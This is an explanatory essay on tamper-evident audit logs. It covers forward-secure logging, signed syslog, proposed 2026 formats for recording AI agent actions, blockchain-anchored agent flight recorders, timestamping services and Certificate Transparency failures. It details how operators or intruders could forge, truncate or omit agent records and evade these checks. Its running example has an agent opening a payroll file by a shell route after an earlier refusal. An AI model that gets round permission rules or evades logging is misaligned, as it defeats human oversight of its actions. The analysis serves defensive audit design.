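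How often a machine should send its log entries elsewhere depends on how often break-ins are expected. For a machine that attackers might take over every minute, the designers recommend sending entries at least every minute. If the machine has a fast, reliable connection that is always open, it can send each entry immediately and doesn't need their scheme. They also point out that preventing deletions, rather than just revealing them, requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a recordable CD or paper. The astronomer Clifford Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

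Signed syslog relies on sending entries off the machine promptly. Syslog is the usual way for computers and network equipment to send log messages to a central collector. RFC 5848, *Signed Syslog Messages*, a standards-track document from 2010 that Kelsey wrote with Jon Callas and Alexander Clemm, adds signature blocks to the stream. Each block lists the hashes of recent messages with their numbers, under one signature, so the collector can detect altered, missing and reordered messages. Message counters may restart from one after a reboot, so the protocol also includes a session number that should go up each time. But the sender doesn't have to change its key from one message to the next, so an intruder who gets the key can sign false versions of earlier messages. The earlier messages are protected because the collector already has them. If the newest messages and their signature blocks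 never arrive, the collector can detect only that the machine has stopped sending.

### When the operator is the attacker

Kelsey described the main limit of his own design in a mailing-list exchange preserved in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006). He wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

Unlike most intruders, the operator of an AI system has access from the start, so it can copy $A_1$ before the logging program erases it and later rewrite the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey's list of uses includes a similar case, in which a computer is run by a partly trusted person who may later want to change the record. The scheme can help there if the person decides to cheat after the keys for the old entries have been erased. If OpenAI had kept its June logs this way and given the first key to an auditor, it could not have edited them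 in September without the auditor being able to detect it, unless it had kept a copy of a key from June or earlier. The auditor would have no way of checking whether it had kept one.

Whoever holds the first key can recompute every key in the log and use them to forge entries. If the operator's own security team holds it, the log is not protected from the operator, and giving it to an outside auditor leaves the log open to forgery by the auditor. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) removed this problem by replacing authentication codes with digital signatures, but according to Ma and Tsudik, that version still does not detect truncation.

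### Three proposals for AI agents

Several Internet-Drafts published in 2026 propose formats for recording what AI agents do. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the RFC series. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress. The three below are proposals by individuals, not standards.

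*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a detailed record for each action or decision. The current version, 01, is dated 19 August 2026. Its intended status is "Standards Track", which is the author's aim and not a decision by the IETF. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies a smaller record, with a signature on every one, and is still at version 00, dated 16 August. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), short for Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, packs a whole session into one file together with a program for checking it. Version 01 came out in September. Stone co-chairs the Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group at the W3C, the web standards body. The group has taken an earlier version of AIVS as a starting point for discussion, but that doesn't make it a W3C standard.

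| | Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Action Receipts (Sahu) | AIVS (Stone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Twelve fields, with the previous record's hash; no signature | Seven fields, including a signature; the previous receipt's hash from the second receipt on | Five files, with eleven fields for each action; no signature |
| Holder of the signing key | The agent, or preferably a separate recorder at higher trust levels | The program beside the agent that enforces its permissions | Whoever produces the file, under a self-declared identity |
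| If someone cuts off the end | A closing record would show it, but is only recommended | Nothing in the log shows it | A signature over the whole session could show it, but the written checks don't make the comparison |
| Omitted records | Possible if the agent keeps its own log; a separate recorder is recommended | They leave no trace | The author claims completeness, but warns that whoever controls the logging can fabricate a session |

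None of the three requires a key that changes as the log grows, so, as Sahu acknowledges, an attacker with the key can edit the history and sign it again from any point. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the attacker could do this only from the break-in onward.

Attackers could realistically break into this kind of software. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agent programs, including the popular OpenClaw. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who takes over the message handling may also get past the file controls. A signing key in the same account would be just as exposed. Stone has the key stored in a file that only the file's owner can read, which doesn't help much if the agent runs as that owner.

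#### Chains without signatures

Signatures are optional in Sharif's log format, so a log can rely on its hash chain alone. As with any unanchored chain, anyone who can rewrite the file can also recompute the hashes. Sharif reports that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. Each session has its own chain, so to change a record from a year ago, the operator has to recompute only the hashes that follow it in the same session. Even if a busy agent's 10,000 records for a day all belonged to one session, recomputing their hashes would take about a second, or about 20 seconds with signatures, if the operator has the key. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system, so that comparing it with the log later would expose the change.

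Signed records also have a weakness. Data protection law sometimes requires a company to delete personal data, so Sharif lets it replace a record with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for the deletion and the original record's hash. Verifiers then accept the break in the chain. The tombstone keeps the original signature, but that signature covers only the original text and can't be used to verify the tombstone's text. In the shop example, the host could replace the record of the agent opening the payroll file with a tombstone citing data protection, a plausible reason. The owner would see that a record had been there, but she couldn't verify the stated reason or the type of action.

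#### Missing endings

Sharif's closing record contains a hash of the whole session and, optionally, the number of records. When that record is missing, he calls the session orphaned and recommends that monitoring software add an artificial closing record that gives crash recovery as the trigger. This seems a mistake, because if an intruder has cut off the end of the log, the software will label the result a crash and close the session. It would be safer to leave the session open until somebody has found out why it stopped.

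Sahu's format deliberately does not detect truncation, because it is meant for places with no network connection and perhaps no outside party to rely on. He tells anyone who needs to detect truncation to store the latest hash and the number of receipts elsewhere.

AIVS should do better because it signs a hash of all the rows in a session, but Stone's written instructions never have the verifier recompute that hash from the rows. The verifier only checks the rows against one another, then checks the signature against a session hash read from a separate file. Someone could therefore delete the last four of eight rows, leave the genuine signature file in place, and pass both checks. Recomputing the hash and comparing it with the signed one would fix this. The checking program also comes in the same package as the log, so whoever alters the log can alter the program to approve it. Stone offers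 a separately distributed copy for companies that forbid running bundled programs, and any recipient who doesn't trust the sender should use that copy.

#### What the hash covers

AIVS has a more serious weakness. Each row's hash covers the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash, but not the inputs, outputs or error message. Stone left these out so that companies could shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain.

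Without a key, a host can therefore change "payroll file" to "invoice file" in the inputs of a signed log, or delete the error message showing that the agent's first request was refused, and every hash and signature remains valid. The source code of any JavaScript the agent runs is saved with its hash among these unprotected inputs, so anyone can replace the two together. Saving the code therefore does not give the "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran" that Stone claims. Sharif avoids this problem by requiring the protected part of the record to include a hash of the inputs to each tool.

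#### Actions that nobody recorded

Stone promises recipients can verify that "every action in the session is accounted for". The chain can't support this, because a program can leave an action out of the log and write the next row without breaking the chain. In his March version, Stone already warned that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. In the current version, he adds that an agent in control of its own logging can fabricate a whole session, and he recommends running the logging separately from the agent.

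Sharif recommends the same separation at his higher trust levels, arguing that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. The recorder may not share the agent's motives, but the operator often runs both and may have its own reasons to omit entries. Having someone other than the operator run the permanent copy of the log would address this better, but Sharif only recommends it in an appendix.

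His rules for high-risk systems also make some omissions visible. Before an agent sends a message, moves money or changes anything else outside itself, the recorder must log the decision to allow it, and afterwards the result. If the operator loses the second record, the first still shows that one is missing. If the recorder misses an action entirely, it logs neither, and detecting that requires testing the logging software itself.

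## Agent Flight Recorder: fixing the time and order of agent records

Sharif and Sahu both tell users to keep a log's latest hash somewhere the operator can't change it, but neither builds that step into his format. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) builds it in by collecting an agent's records into batches and posting one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep and extend together so that no single party can rewrite it. The design is mainly meant for disputes between organisations. If one company's agent hands a task to another company's agent and the result does damage, neither company will want to rely on a log on the other's server.

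### The contents of an event

The recorder intercepts the agent's tool calls and writes one event with eight fields for each action. The last column below shows the values for record 6 of the shop owner's morning, when the agent opened the payroll file by another route.

| Field | Contents | For record 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call that the model proposed | Read the payroll file with a shell command |
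| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts and their version | The file rule didn't cover shell commands, so the call went through |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | Nobody |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The command, with the file's location |
| Effects | The result, the change or the error | The contents of the file |
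| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent had read, earlier tool outputs, and the environment (testing or production) | The invoice folder and the earlier refusal, in production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, its tools and its add-ons | The versions in use that morning |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that asked for the action, and the limits of its authority | No other agent |

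The owner would learn from these fields that one of the host's rules had a gap and that no person had approved the action. The host could still write a false approval into the log, so the designers recommend that the approver sign a token for the specific action.

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning text varies between providers and versions, it can expose private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The log therefore contains only monitoring reports, not self-reports.

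The recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately from the log. For each event, the log holds a short record with a number, a time, the name of the tool, a hash of the content and the hash of the previous record. An auditor who wants to read three events out of a thousand can get the keys to those three and no others.

### From records to a public root

The hash chain fixes the order of the records. Agents often call several tools at once, so the recorder puts the results in a single sequence, numbers them, and marks those whose calls ran at the same time. Without those marks, a reader might assume that one result led to another because it arrived first.

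After a set number of events, 100 in most of the tests, the recorder closes an *epoch* and builds a Merkle tree over its records. Seven hashes are then enough to prove that one record is among the hundred. The recorder joins the tree's root $M_t$ to the result for the previous epoch:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}),$$

with 32 zero bytes in place of $R_{t-1}$ for the very first epoch. Only $R_t$ goes on the blockchain, in a transaction to a small program there, along with a hash of the previous root. The program also stores the epoch's number, the address that sent it, and the time of the block.

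To check record 6, an auditor hashes up the tree from the record to get $M_t$. She then joins $M_t$ to $R_{t-1}$, which she can read from the previous anchor, hashes the two, and compares the result with the published $R_t$. If the host has deleted a whole epoch, the next published root won't match the one computed from the root before the gap. As with any anchor, rewriting an older record would also produce the wrong root.

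Publishing the root also exposes forks, the designers' term for split views, because only one version of a log can match it. If the host publishes a root for each version, the earlier root for an epoch counts under the design's rules, and a later, conflicting one is evidence of misconduct.

That rule applies to roots from one address, and the owner and the auditor have to learn the address from somewhere. The designers suggest a signed statement from the operator. A host that ran two recorders under two addresses could give each reader a different statement, and both logs would then verify. The two readers would have to compare addresses, which is the old problem of comparing roots in a smaller form. (The next section deals with outside witnesses, who do such comparing for a living.)

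### The earliest and latest time of a record

Every record carries a timestamp from the recorder's own clock. If the host sets that clock, it can give a record any date and time, so the timestamp is only as trustworthy as the host.

An anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time. If a block from 12:10 contains the root of an epoch, every record in that epoch existed by 12:10, because nobody could have computed the root without the records' hashes. The anchor doesn't show how much earlier a record was created. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) points out that someone could hold data for years before getting a timestamp. To show that a record is recent, its author has to include something that nobody could have known until recently.

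Bennett (2003), in *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication*, compares the two bounds to older tricks. A kidnapper photographs a hostage with that day's newspaper to prove the hostage was alive that day. An inventor mails himself a description of his invention and keeps the postmarked envelope to prove he had the idea by the postmark date. Bennett replaces the newspaper with a *randomness beacon*, a public service that issues unpredictable numbers on a schedule. NIST, the American standards institute, runs one that publishes a new value every minute, and *OConsent* (2022) uses these values to show that someone gave consent after a certain minute.

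Suppose that the shop owner's agent works under both bounds:

1. At 12:00 a beacon publishes the value $V$.
2. At 12:01 the agent opens the payroll file, and the logging program writes a record that includes $V$.
3. At 12:10 the host publishes a root that covers the record.

The owner can conclude only that somebody completed the record between 12:00 and 12:10. If the host holds the record until 12:09, changes "payroll file" to "invoice file", recomputes the hashes and publishes the new root at 12:10, everything verifies. Even then, the time inside the record can read 12:01. A signing key that the host can't reach would prevent the change of wording, but the host could still delay the record for nine minutes without leaving a trace.

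The host can also publish the root on time and deliver the record a month later. The owner can't read the record during that month, but once it arrives she can prove that it already existed when the month began.

The lower bound is weaker for a log than for the videos Bennett considered. He proposed using the beacon to set the lighting of a scene or choose an action for the person on camera, such as touching their nose or blowing soap bubbles, so that a forger would have to fake the result within minutes. A forger who wrote a false log entry last week needs only a fraction of a second at 12:00 to paste in $V$. The value proves that the record is fresh only if the host can't compose records, for instance because a sealed device adds the value and signs the result.

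Agent Flight Recorder sets only the upper bound on when an epoch was created. Each epoch contains the previous root, but the recorder computed that root itself, so an operator could prepare a series of epochs in advance. Putting the hash of a recent block into each epoch would fix this and add almost no overhead. *OConsent* already offers Bitcoin blocks as an alternative to the NIST beacon.

The host must not learn any public value a design uses early. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) lists this as a property of a beacon, along with issuing only one value for each time. Outsiders can't verify that a beacon's values stay secret until release, because a dishonest operator could generate them long in advance and leak them to friends. Bennett proposes combining several independent beacons with exclusive or, an operation whose result is unpredictable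 as long as one input is. Each beacon first publishes a hash of its next value, then reveals the value a few seconds later. Otherwise, the last operator to publish could see the other values and choose its own to produce any result it wanted.

No timestamp can show that an earlier document never existed. OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare intrusion in August. An anchored copy of the security team's write-up would confirm that the write-up existed by 12 August, but the blockchain would contain no sign of any unanchored write-up from July.

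### Where the time comes from

A blockchain is one of several outside sources of time. The oldest in common use is the *timestamping authority*, a third party with a good clock and a signing key. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, defines the standard protocol. The client sends only a hash of the document, so the authority never sees the document itself. The authority returns a signed token with the hash, the time and a serial number.

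A token can include the accuracy of its time, down to the microsecond. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, a reader can tell which came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart, unless the authority guarantees the order.

The weakness is the reliance on one organisation. If the authority lies about the time, its tokens still look valid. If someone steals its key, the thief can backdate tokens, and readers can no longer trust any token made with that key unless the authority's records show which are genuine. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities. They also allow an organisation to run its own authority, but if the shop's host did that, the owner would be relying on the host's clock again.

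Roughtime makes it possible to catch a lying time server. Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, describe a protocol for devices that need the approximate time, and the IESG, the body that approves IETF documents, has cleared it for publication as an experimental RFC. The client sends a server a nonce, and the server signs an answer that depends on the nonce and gives a time with a margin of error. The client then asks another server, using a nonce that it computes from the answer it just received:

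$$n_2 = H(\text{answer}_1 \,\|\, \text{random value}).$$

Nobody could have computed $n_2$ before the first answer existed, so the second server must have signed later. Suppose server A returns 12:00:10 and server B, asked afterwards, returns 11:58:00, each with a margin of one second. At least one answer must be wrong, and the client can prove the contradiction to anyone by sharing both answers and the random value. Google's *Roughtime Ecosystem* adds that a single contradiction doesn't show which server is at fault, and that the client needs more chained requests to find out.

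The client queries at least three servers, run by different parties, then queries them again in the same order. The second round reveals a slow clock on the server queried first. If server B answers 11:58:00 and server A then answers 12:00:10, two minutes could have passed between the requests. But if B answers 11:58 again in the second round, its answer contradicts A's earlier one.

Roughtime's margin of error is a whole number of seconds and can't be zero. Roughtime is meant for setting clocks, but a logging program could also use it to date records. If the program derives the nonce it sends from a record's hash and a random value, the server's answer shows that the record existed by the time the server answered. Copying that answer into the next record shows that the next record was written after the answer.

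OpenTimestamps, which Peter Todd announced in 2016, uses Bitcoin to timestamp records, so no one has to appoint an authority. Servers gather the hashes that arrive within each second into a Merkle tree, combine those trees into larger ones, and put the top hash into a Bitcoin transaction. Because many hashes share one transaction, the service can be free for users. A dishonest server can't produce a false timestamp, because the proof links each hash to a Bitcoin block. At worst, the server can go offline before delivering the complete proof, so the software uses two servers by default.

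The price is precision. Confirmation takes a few hours, and Todd considers a block's time very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly within a day. Miners, who assemble the blocks, also set the times, and some might backdate. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposes taking the latest time among several consecutive blocks and adding two hours. If half of the mining power were dishonest, the chance that at least one of seven blocks came from an honest miner would be

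$$1 - 0.5^7 \approx 99\%.$$

Tom Harding objected on the same mailing list that dishonest miners could build a rival chain of blocks. Todd conceded that his formula assumes they won't give up income to build one, but noted that a reader with an up-to-date copy of Bitcoin's main chain would reject the rival chain.

| | Whom the reader must trust | How fine the time is |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 | One authority, for both its clock and its key | As the token states, down to microseconds |
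| Roughtime | Several independent servers not to lie in the same way | Seconds |
| OpenTimestamps | The majority of Bitcoin's mining power | Two or three hours, almost certainly within a day |

With OpenTimestamps, the ten-minute window in the shop would grow to several hours, which is still narrow enough to expose a log rewritten a month later. *Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018) combines the methods. An authority timestamps one block, the token goes into the next block, and the authority timestamps that block too. The second block's time must therefore fall between the times on the authority's two tokens.

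A timestamp alone also doesn't show that a record is the only version. Todd gives the example of chat logs, where someone who expects a dispute can timestamp two conflicting versions and later produce the one that suits them. The host could do the same with the shop's log. Agent Flight Recorder addresses this by allowing only one root per epoch, as long as everyone knows the recorder's address.

### The cost of a narrow window

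Publishing roots more often gives an intruder or operator less time to rewrite records before a root covers them. To estimate the cost of publishing, Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 roots to Base Sepolia, a test network. Each used about 91,800 units of *gas*, the unit of work that Ethereum and related networks charge for. They then assumed prices for Ethereum and for a layer-2 network, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The figures below are for 100,000 events at one event per second, or about 28 hours of uninterrupted work.

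| Events per epoch | Window | Cost on Ethereum (dollars) | Cost on layer 2 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 68,850 | 22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 13,770 | 4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 6,885 | 2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | 1,377 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 689 | 0.23 |

The $2.30 is the cost of 1,000 roots at 0.01 billionths of an ether per unit of gas, with ether at $2,500. Fees change a lot, so the exact sum matters little, but cost is clearly no reason to leave a window of hours on a layer-2 network.

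The windows in the table are less reliable than the costs, because an epoch closes after a set number of events rather than a set time. The shop's agent produces eight records a morning. With 100-event epochs, the recorder would publish its first root on the thirteenth morning, and until then the host could rewrite record 6. Closing epochs at fixed time intervals would solve this. At the designers' prices, publishing one root a minute, even when the agent is idle, would cost about $3.30 a day.

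A fixed schedule would also make it easier to notice an operator who delays publication on purpose. The designers list such delay among their system's limits and say that somebody outside has to watch for it. Delays can also be unintentional, since many layer-2 networks rely on one operator to put transactions into blocks. When the recorder can't get a root published, the agent carries on and the window grows. The silent Russian stations would have had the same trouble. Lodging a hash abroad each day would have shown whether their late data was the original data, but a station unable to send its data would also have been unable to send the hash.

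### Tests of speed and tampering

The evaluation compares five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. It used synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 events across eight kinds of tool call. The last three columns of the table give the share of attacks the system detected. A microsecond is a millionth of a second.

| Configuration | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions | Reorderings | Forks |
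|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With published roots | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to a plain log, which already takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The paper describes the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the amount added. One event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also builds and signs a transaction. That is still short compared with most tool calls, and a production version could do this work in the background.

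The designers also replayed five real traces from SWE-agent, a program that language models use to fix software bugs. The full system added about 14 microseconds to each of the 38 events in these traces. The designers used the traces only to measure overhead, so all the evidence on tampering comes from synthetic logs.

Agent Flight Recorder tested tampering at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, including the last two. The hash chain's 90% detection rate therefore means that it caught the change at nine of the ten positions. It missed the change to the final record because there was no later record to check it against. The chain caught the others only because the simulated attacker changed a record without recomputing the later hashes. An operator who recomputed them would have escaped detection at every position. The Merkle trees have the same weakness if the operator also holds their roots,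 so only the configuration with published roots offers much protection against an operator.

The full system's perfect score also depends on which records the designers attacked. A log of 10,000 events divides into exactly 100 epochs of 100, so every record they attacked was in a closed epoch. A real attacker would target the records written since the last root. Schneier and Kelsey's erased keys would help with those records, at least against an intruder who arrives after the recorder has written them. The paper acknowledges that detecting a log cut short after a takeover requires a copy stored elsewhere.

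The designers call their system the only configuration they tested that lets a neutral party verify the log. This is true, but they didn't test a timestamping authority or any other alternative. They acknowledge that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping authority or a shared log.

The structured fields made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned just that one. But the designers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so searches in real cases would probably be less precise.

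### Unrecorded actions and unreadable records

The design explicitly does not try to guarantee complete records. Publishing roots doesn't reveal actions that bypassed the recorder, or events that the operator dropped before the recorder numbered them. The designers suggest a future improvement: running the gateway to the agent's tools in a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders could check that it runs the published code. An agent with another way out of the machine could still avoid the gateway.

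Like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the design doesn't protect entries written after a takeover. The recorder chains and publishes false entries like any others, and the roots show only that the entries existed by a certain time.

A root also can't restore a record that the host has lost or refuses to hand over. It is only 32 bytes on a blockchain, enough to confirm a record that somebody produces. Agent Flight Recorder leaves storage and disclosure to a separate agreement between the operator and its customers or regulator. Without such an agreement, the host could give the owner only the short form of record 6, with the tool's name and the time, and keep the decryption key, though she would at least know that it was withholding something.

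The host might also claim that it had to destroy the key under data protection law. The designers note that deleting an event's key alone erases nothing, because the operator can compute it again from the key for the whole epoch. The epoch's key can in turn be computed again from a master secret. A host that claims to have erased record 6 can therefore still read it unless the epoch's key and the master secret are also destroyed, or the operator replaces this way of deriving keys.

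## Certificate Transparency: several logs and outside witnesses

Agent Flight Recorder uses a blockchain to stop an operator from keeping two versions of a log. Website certificate logs run on ordinary servers without a blockchain. Outsiders check them continuously, and browsers stop relying on a log if its operator signs two conflicting histories. They are the largest working example of logs designed so that readers can check the operator.

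A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a website, and a browser accepts one from any certificate authority on its list. In 2011 intruders broke into one of these authorities, DigiNotar, and issued malicious certificates, which the owners of the affected sites had no reliable way to notice. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, in which authorities record their certificates in public logs so that site owners can look for ones they didn't request.

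### Promises and deadlines

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, describe version 2.0 of the system. That version never came into wide use, but the main mechanism is the same in the logs that browsers rely on:

1. The authority sends the certificate it is about to issue to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it, with the time.
3. The authority puts the promises inside the finished certificate, and the website shows them to every browser that connects.
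4. Within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*, the log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs a new *tree head*, which states the number of entries, the root and the time.
5. Monitors download the new entries, and a site's owner who finds an unexpected certificate asks the authority to revoke it.

The promise lets a website use its certificate immediately, before the log has added it to the tree. Until the log adds it, nobody can look the certificate up there. Older logs commonly have 24 hours to do so, and they may also give monitors a tree head that is up to 24 hours old. A bad certificate can therefore be in use for 48 hours before anyone can inspect it in the log, and detecting it still requires someone to do so.

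After the deadline, anyone with a promise can ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the signed promise is evidence against the log's operator. But a browser that asks for a proof reveals to the log which site its user visited, so Laurie and colleagues would rather have the website send the proof along with its certificate.

### Proving that a log only grew

Besides reading new entries, a monitor must check that the log still contains all the earlier ones, unchanged. A *consistency proof* lets it do this with a few hashes, without downloading millions of entries again.

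Suppose that a log has four entries and the monitor has kept its root:

$$R_4 = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

Three more entries arrive. Entries 5 and 6 form a pair, entry 7 has no partner yet, and the new root is

$$h_{567} = H(h_{56} \,\|\, h_7), \qquad R_7 = H(R_4 \,\|\, h_{567}).$$

The log sends the monitor $R_7$ and one more hash, $h_{567}$. The monitor hashes its own copy of $R_4$ together with $h_{567}$ and compares the result with $R_7$. If they match, both trees have the same first four entries in the same order.

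If the operator had changed entry 2 overnight, the left half of the new tree would have some other hash, $h'_{1234}$. To pass the check, the operator would need a value $x$ for which

$$H(R_4 \,\|\, x) = H(h'_{1234} \,\|\, h_{567}),$$

which means finding two different inputs with the same hash.

Four is a convenient number to start from, because the old root survives as a node of the new tree. With three entries the old root was $H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_3)$, which appears nowhere in the tree of seven. The log then sends four hashes, $h_3$, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{567}$, and the monitor rebuilds both roots from them:

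$$R_3 = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_3), \qquad R_7 = H\big(H(h_{12} \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)) \,\|\, h_{567}\big).$$

The same $h_{12}$ and $h_3$ go into both, so the first three entries haven't changed. A proof for a log of $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes. For 65 million entries that is 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

The proof says nothing about whether entries 5 to 7 are any good. For that the monitor has to download them and read them.

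### Two histories that both verify

Now suppose that a dishonest authority and a dishonest log operator work together against a bank. Everyone has seen $R_4$. From there the operator continues the log in two ways. In one tree, entry 6 is a false certificate for the bank's website. In the other, entry 6 is a genuine certificate for a bakery. The roots are

$$R_7 = H(R_4 \,\|\, h_{567}) \quad\text{and}\quad R'_7 = H(R_4 \,\|\, h'_{567}).$$

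The operator sends $R_7$ to the browser of a customer it wants to deceive, with a valid inclusion proof for the false certificate. The bank's monitor gets $R'_7$ and finds a bakery's certificate instead. Both consistency proofs from $R_4$ verify, and the log has signed both tree heads. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade their audits this way, and that readers must therefore still trust each log to some extent.

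The operator must keep the two readers from ever comparing tree heads, because no later tree can be consistent with both $R_7$ and $R'_7$. If the customer and the bank exchange tree heads for seven entries, they will have two different roots for the same log, both signed by the log, and can show them to anyone. If one has a tree head for seven entries and the other for nine, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the log can't produce. Engineers call this exchange *gossip*. RFC 9162 leaves the details to future research, and browsers again have a privacy problem, since what a browser has seen reveals which sites its user has visited.

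A *witness* is an independent party that compares a log's tree heads before readers rely on them. It stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the log presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof between the two and signs the new head if the proof is valid. An honest witness that has signed $R_7$ will not sign $R'_7$, so readers who require witness signatures don't need to find one another to compare tree heads.

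Witnesses protect against a split view only if enough of them must sign each tree. With four witnesses and two required signatures, the operator can get $R_7$ signed by two witnesses and $R'_7$ by the other two, without any witness doing anything wrong. If three signatures are required, the two trees need six in total, so at least two witnesses would have to dishonestly sign both. For $n$ witnesses and $k$ required signatures, a split view takes at least $2k - n$ dishonest witnesses.

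A witness's signature means that, since the witness last signed, the log has kept all its earlier entries unchanged and only added new ones after them. The witness doesn't read the entries, so it would also sign a log full of false certificates.

### Why browsers want several promises

Ordinary website certificates carry no witness signatures. Browsers reduce the risk more crudely, by requiring promises from more than one log. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs promises from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two of the logs must have different operators. When the promises are inside the certificate, as they usually are, at least one log must still be in good standing when the browser checks. If a certificate doesn't meet these requirements, it fails the check and the visitor can't reach the site in the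 normal way.

Requiring two operators means that a dishonest authority has to corrupt both. Until April 2022, Chrome instead required that one of the promises come from a Google log. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced that condition with the current two-operator rule. Having several promises also keeps websites running when a log breaks down, which matters more in practice than one might expect.

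Chrome stops enforcing the requirement for promises if it has gone 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of approved logs. This is sensible, because a browser with an old list would reject good certificates from new logs. But somebody who can block a computer's updates for 70 days can also turn off the requirement.

### Logs that failed

Andrew Ayer, a software engineer, runs a monitor called Cert Spotter that has caught many of the known failures. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) describes one that began with an outage at Amazon's storage service on 28 February 2017. The security company Venafi had restored its log from an old backup, and at 22:23 GMT the log published a tree head that didn't fit the log's history. Venafi's staff noticed within two minutes and stopped the server, but nine monitors already had the tree head. Ayer reported the fault publicly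 a little over an hour and a half after it happened.

Venafi said that it had lost no certificates. Ben Laurie, who helped design the system, argued for keeping the log if that proved true, because every certificate would then be public, which was the system's purpose. Ryan Sleevi, who handled the case for Chrome, answered that outsiders can't know which promises a log has issued between two tree heads, so a promised certificate could have disappeared undetected. Venafi later stated that it had issued no promises in the interval. Ayer objected that the bad tree head would remain permanently, and every program that encountered it would raise the alarm again unless somebody built a system for revoking tree heads. Chrome dropped the log, and *Upcoming Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2017) gave sites that served its promises directly until 28 March to switch.

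In 2016, the certificate authority Izenpe's log showed two conflicting trees because its test server used the same key as its production server. Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, pointed out that any dishonest operator could blame a test server, and that accepting this excuse would make the whole system worthless. Chrome rejected the excuse and stopped trusting the log on 30 May.

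A test system caused the next split too. On 4 November 2020 at 12:21:03 UTC, the Trust Asia 2021 log signed a tree head for 228,935 entries, although it had passed that size two weeks earlier and by then held about 454,600. Another observer's collection contained the correct tree head from less than a second later. Ayer (2020) posted the proof in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* at 15:09, under three hours after the signature. The operator had seen only many server errors, which it attributed to heavy traffic, and it asked Ayer how he had found the problem. It later traced the fault to a machine from a cloned test system that had connected to the real one. By the operator's own timeline, that machine went online over an hour after the log signed the bad tree head, so the explanation may be incomplete. Chrome announced on 17 November that it would retire the affected logs.

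The smallest fault on record was a single flipped bit in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021 at 01:02 UTC, Ayer's monitor downloaded 65,569,149 entries from the log and computed a root that didn't match the signed one. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, where one bit of the hash had flipped before the log signed the tree, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. DigiCert couldn't repair the log because finding a certificate to fit the wrong hash is infeasible, and signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have created a split view. Google's monitoring had also detected the fault, and *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) set the log's retirement for 21 July.

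Retiring a log even when a cosmic ray caused its failure spares Chrome from judging anyone's motives. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, says that Chrome can't distinguish accidental misbehaviour from intentional. Chrome can apply such a strict rule because promises a log made before its retirement still count towards a certificate's total, as long as another log is in good standing, and Yeti's failure broke no websites.

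Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025.

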